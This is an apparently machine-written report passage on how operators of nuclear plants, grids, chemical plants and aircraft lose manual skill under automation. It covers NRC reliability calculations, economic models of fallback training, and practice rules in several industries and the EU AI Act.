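This result holds however the organisation weighs its costs, but the 10% loss per period and the four periods are invented. The team would need 1.17 at a loss of 5% per period and 1.95 at 20%. The calculation also assumes that people lose a fixed share of their remaining skill each period. If they lost a fixed amount of 0.1 each period, which is closer to the straight line that Tatel fitted to real skills, 1.3 would be enough.

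Scheduled training reduces the reserve of skill a team needs. If refreshers added 0.1 in every period, a skill of 1 would stay at 1 and the team would need no reserve. This is a good reason to hold regular refreshers rather than wait to retrain until something has gone wrong.

Most control-room takeovers last minutes or hours, which is too short for new training to help, so the crew has only the skill it brought to the shift. The reserve matters more in a long failure, such as a cyberattack that disables a grid company's balancing software for weeks. The same arithmetic can help space refreshers. An operator who has a refresher every three periods would need a skill of 1.372 right after each one to still have 1 before the next.

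### Which workers a company would train

In *Managing the Human Fallback*, Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) model a firm whose AI does a job better than its workers do. The firm chooses how much of the work to route through a worker. Routing more through the worker lowers output today but maintains the skill that the firm needs when the AI fails.

Their model separates improvements in an AI's capability, which is how well it performs when it works, from improvements in its reliability, which is how often it works. If workers cannot change employers, a more reliable future AI lowers the firm's investment in skill, while a more capable one has no effect. This is because the worker's skill affects later output only when the AI is down, and the AI's capability doesn't matter then.

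This seems to contradict Gan and Gan's result that a checker that is better while it works does reduce skill. The results differ because Gan and Gan assume that people still add useful evidence while the checker works, so a better checker can replace some of what they add. The workers in Singh and colleagues' model add nothing useful until the AI fails. A control room can contain both situations. An operator who checks a recommended diagnosis resembles Gan and Gan's team, while one who watches an AI run a distillation column is closer to Singh and colleagues' worker.

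Singh and colleagues also calculate how involved workers must stay to keep their skill from shrinking:

involvement needed = forgetting rate ÷ (forgetting rate + learning rate × chance that the AI fails)

In one example, the forgetting rate is 0.3 and the learning rate is 0.5. If the AI fails 45% of the time, workers need to stay involved in 57% of the work to keep their skill. At a failure rate of 5% they would need to stay involved in 92%, and at 1% in 98%, which would leave little point in having the AI. This is an algebraic version of Bainbridge's argument that the rarer failures are, the less people learn from them. But the calculation assumes that workers need real failures to learn from, and an instructor can stage a failure in a simulator however reliable the plant is.

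The firm sets a target, the level of skill that is just worth having when the AI fails, and gives workers enough practice to reach it rather than trying to make everyone an expert. The least skilled workers get the most practice because they have the most to learn and are cheaper to employ. Workers who would stay above the target without practice get none, and their skill declines. A plant that followed this policy would make sure its newest operators were adequate but slowly lose its best operators' expertise.

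The pattern can reverse if workers can change employers. Firms that pay similar wages may compete by offering jobs that build skill, which appeal most to workers who are already skilled. But a firm loses its investment when a trained worker leaves, so if workers care little about building skill, it trains them less than it would if they couldn't leave. Competition between employers is probably weaker for US reactor operators than for airline pilots, who can take much of their skill to a competitor, because a reactor operator's licence covers only one facility and makes the skill harder to sell elsewhere.

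Both models describe what a firm would choose for itself. In Singh's model, the firm loses only output when a worker handles a failure badly. But a failed takeover at a nuclear plant or on a grid can harm people who have no say in the training budget, and rules on practice exist partly to protect them.

### From time margin to failure probability

To decide how much skill is enough, a regulator needs to know how likely a takeover is to fail. Nuclear engineers estimate this with human reliability analysis. The current US method, from 2022, is NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*. It combines the chance that the crew makes a mistake with the chance that it runs out of time:

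chance of failure = 1 − (1 − chance of a mistake) × (1 − chance of running out of time)

The second part is the time margin with uncertainty added. A few crews take much longer than the rest, so analysts describe both the time needed and the time available with a range. In one of NRC's examples, half of the crews finish within 20 minutes and 95% within 24. The median time available is 30 minutes. The typical margin is therefore 10 minutes, but there is still a 0.29% chance that a slow crew faces a fast-moving event and runs out of time.

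That figure depends heavily on the analyst's assumptions. If the time available is exactly 30 minutes, the chance falls to 0.013%, but if the time follows a differently shaped curve with the same median, the chance rises to 2.5%. A conference paper from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability from the Convolution* (2024), also argues against single estimates because they can hide the risk from differences between crews and plant conditions.

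The method changes the interpretation of the cooling-pump example, in which the operator needed 14 minutes and had 12. The table uses 14 minutes as the median time needed, with the spread that NRC recommends for actions inside a control room.

| Case | Time needed | Time available | Margin | Chance of being too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14 min | 12 min | −2 min | 71% |
| Faster diagnosis through practice | 13 min | 12 min | −1 min | 61% |
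| Earlier alarm | 14 min | 20 min | +6 min | 10% |
| Both | 13 min | 20 min | +7 min | 6% |

The operator can still succeed with a negative margin, and has a one in ten chance of failing even with a margin of six minutes. The true risk is probably higher, because the operator has to send a colleague out to the spare pump, and tasks outside the control room vary more in how long they take.

### Whether the analysis counts time since practice

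The NRC's method does count time since training, but only as one of many adjustments to the chance of error. Training within the past six months leaves the basic error rates unchanged, while a gap of 6 to 12 months multiplies them by 1.2. After more than four years, errors in noticing a problem become 5 times as likely, and errors in understanding it, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision become 10 times as likely.

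One of NRC's worked examples shows how much this could matter. A reactor has shut down automatically, but the pumps that should supply its steam generators with water have failed. Once the instrument readings call for it, the crew has about 20 minutes to cool the reactor another way, by opening relief valves and pumping water straight in. This takes 8 to 11 minutes, so there is almost no chance of running out of time, and the analysts put the total chance of failure at 0.82%. They assumed that licensed operators have adequate training and applied no penalty. Applying NRC's own multipliers to the example gives:

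| Time since training | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Under 6 months | 0.82% |
| 6 to 12 months | 0.94% |
| Over 4 years | 4.6% |

Analysts can include skill decay, but the NRC's template for control-room actions includes a ready-made sentence for leaving it out. Leaving it out may be reasonable for a US reactor crew, which trains often, but it would be a poor default for an industry without such training.

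The multipliers are also less precise than they look. NRC derived them from limited error data, with some interpolation and engineering judgement. They are based on training, so an operator who last took manual control in a simulator five months ago gets no penalty, even after ten years without doing it on the plant. NRC lists recent training among the factors that can change how long a crew takes, but does not quantify the effect. Watkins, Grasso and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6* that much of NRC's human factors guidance rests on data from other fields, such as aviation and defence. Their simulator studies examined workload, performance and trust under two degrees of automation, but did not address what crews forget over months.

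Familiarity with the event matters more than recent training in the NRC's figures. The basic chance of misunderstanding a situation is 1% for an event that crews have trained for but rarely meet, 10% for an unfamiliar one, and 30% for one as rare as the Fukushima accident. This fits the finding that airline pilots did much worse when a rehearsed emergency came unannounced.

### What the rules require

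A rule can require regular practice (the flow in Gan and Gan's model), test current skill (the stock), or do both. Rules differ widely between industries.

| People covered | Practice required | Test of skill |
|---|---|---|
| US reactor operators | A minimum number of shifts each quarter, plus regular exercises | Operating test every year, plus a written examination |
| US airline pilots | Three take-offs and landings in 90 days | Regular proficiency checks |
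| North American grid operators | Yearly training in restoring power, plus drills | Examination for the first certificate |
| US chemical-plant operators | Refresher at least every three years | Chosen by the employer |
| People who oversee high-risk AI in the EU | None specified | None specified |

US reactor operators have the strictest rules. *Subpart F—Licenses*, in the online US federal regulations (eCFR), requires them to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per calendar quarter. Those who fall short must work 40 hours under supervision, including a full tour of the plant, before returning to their duties. All operators must also complete a requalification programme at least every two years and pass an operating test every year.

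The standard programme lists 27 manoeuvres and faults. Operators practise 12 of them every year, including start-ups, manual control of the water supply and loss of coolant. They practise the other 15 every two years, including the failure of an automatic control system that affects the nuclear reaction. They can do most of this practice on a simulator. The programme therefore gives them regular practice on events that almost never happen, which is what the reserve calculation favours.

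The shift requirement does much less to maintain manual skill. eCFR defines active work as holding a position on the shift crew that requires a licence, so an operator could go three months without operating a control by hand and still meet the minimum. The shifts probably help operators stay familiar with the plant, but operators need the exercises to keep the rarer skills. A two-year gap between exercises should raise the error rate by more than 20%, according to NRC's multipliers.

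A plant can also replace the standard list with a programme based on its own analysis of each job. US plants rank tasks by difficulty, importance and frequency to decide what operators should train on and how often. *Training Task List Reviews*, from the industry's trade body, the Nuclear Energy Institute, recommended that plants repeat this analysis less often to save administrative work. That is sensible while jobs stay the same. After a plant automates something, however, the frequency scores are out of date, and operators need more training on the tasks they have just stopped doing.

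US airline pilots may fly passengers only if they have made three take-offs and landings in that type of aircraft in the past 90 days. This requirement is low. The long-haul pilots who flew less precisely in the German study averaged two to four landings a month, or 6 to 12 in 90 days, which is at least twice the required number. A landing also counts even if the pilot left the autopilot on until the last few minutes.

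The US aviation regulator recognized the problem and in 2013 encouraged airlines to include more manual flying in training and ordinary flights, as Gan and Gan recount. In 2016 the Transportation Department's inspector general audited the results and found that the regulator had no process to ensure that pilots trained to use and monitor automation also stayed proficient at flying by hand. The regulator measured neither their manual skill nor how often they flew by hand, and it was poorly placed to find out the latter.

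Grid operators in North America must hold a certificate from NERC, which they earn by passing an examination and keep mainly by completing approved training hours, some in simulations. NERC's standards also require yearly training in restoring the grid after a blackout, and regional coordinators must run two restoration drills a year. These rules cover the rarest and hardest job well, but they give less assurance that operators can handle a smaller failure, such as a day of balancing the grid by hand because the software is down. An operator may complete every required hour without ever having tried this.

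The rules for chemical plants are looser still. The US rule on process safety requires refresher training at least every three years, and more often if necessary, with the employer deciding the frequency in consultation with its operators. The employer must check that operators understood the training but can choose how. The rule doesn't require a licence or a minimum amount of manual operation. People lose about half of what they gained in accuracy in six and a half months, much less than the three years allowed between refreshers, and advanced process control removes much of the practice in between. Good companies do far more than the rule requires.

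Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively and remain aware of the tendency to trust it too much. Article 26 requires organisations that use it to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Gan and Gan point out that the Act does not specify how those people should stay competent once the AI does the routine work, or how to check that they could manage without it.

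These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, which include safety components in the supply of electricity, gas, heating and water, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate. Chemical production is not on the Act's list, and conventional software such as the Nordic balancing algorithm may not count as AI.

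### Why a yearly test can miss the decline

Gan and Gan suggest applying three elements of the reactor rules to other work that people share with automation: a minimum amount of unaided work, a regular unaided test, and a supervised return for anyone who falls below the minimum. They would base the minimum on how many errors people must be able to catch, not on hours.

Measuring skill precisely takes a long time. Gan and Gan calculate that even 100 faulty and 100 sound cases would measure the intermediate team's skill only to within about 0.8 units either way, while the team would lose 0.37 units in a period without practice. At ten minutes per case, those 200 cases would take an operator more than 33 hours. A yearly test with a handful of scenarios can identify an operator who has become dangerous, but it has little chance of showing that one is slightly worse than last year. Regulators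 could pool the scores of many operators, which would reveal a decline across an industry well before it showed up in any one person.

### Designs that need no takeover

If a plant can reach a safe state by itself, its operators may need little skill or even none. Many chemical plants have protective systems that close valves and stop the process when a pressure or temperature passes its limit. This is Bainbridge's automatic protection, and it helps explain why regulators accept looser rules on practice there. Such systems only work for dangers that the designers anticipated and the sensors can detect. Each shutdown also leads to a start-up, one of the harder manual jobs and one that operators rarely get to practise.

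A process can remain dangerous after it is stopped. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the nuclear reaction stops, so the crew in the NRC's example still had to find another way to cool it. Some newer designs remove this heat without pumps or human help, for instance by letting hot coolant rise and cool water sink.

US rules now recognise a new category of "generally licensed reactor operators". When the NRC proposed the rules in 2024, it intended this category for plants that can deal with accidents without any action by an operator. These plants must still run training, examination and proficiency programmes, according to CustomsMobile, a site that republishes federal regulations. The rules published in eCFR also let a plant depart from its licence conditions in an emergency if public safety requires it immediately, but only with the approval of a senior operator or a generally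 licensed one. Even where the design needs no operator takeover, the regulator wants someone there who can judge when to depart from the rules.

An aircraft cannot stop in the same way, because its wings only hold it up while it moves through the air. If the engines shut down, it begins to descend, and it reaches a safe state only on the ground. The Qantas A380 landed an hour and three-quarters after its engine broke apart. The nearest equivalent to an automatic shutdown is an automatic landing, and some small aircraft have an emergency system that can land them if the pilot collapses. Such a system needs working sensors and controls, which the Air France autopilot did not have.

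On a grid, a shutdown is itself the harm that operators are trying to prevent. The Spanish power stations that disconnected in April 2025 protected their own equipment but together blacked out Spain and Portugal. Cutting off some customers can sometimes save the rest of a grid, as it could have in 2003, but not when the voltage is already too high, as it was in Spain. Few operators have ever restarted a grid outside a drill. Most power stations need outside electricity to start, so operators have to begin with the few that don't, connect customers a block at a time, and keep each small, unstable section in balance while they join it to the next.
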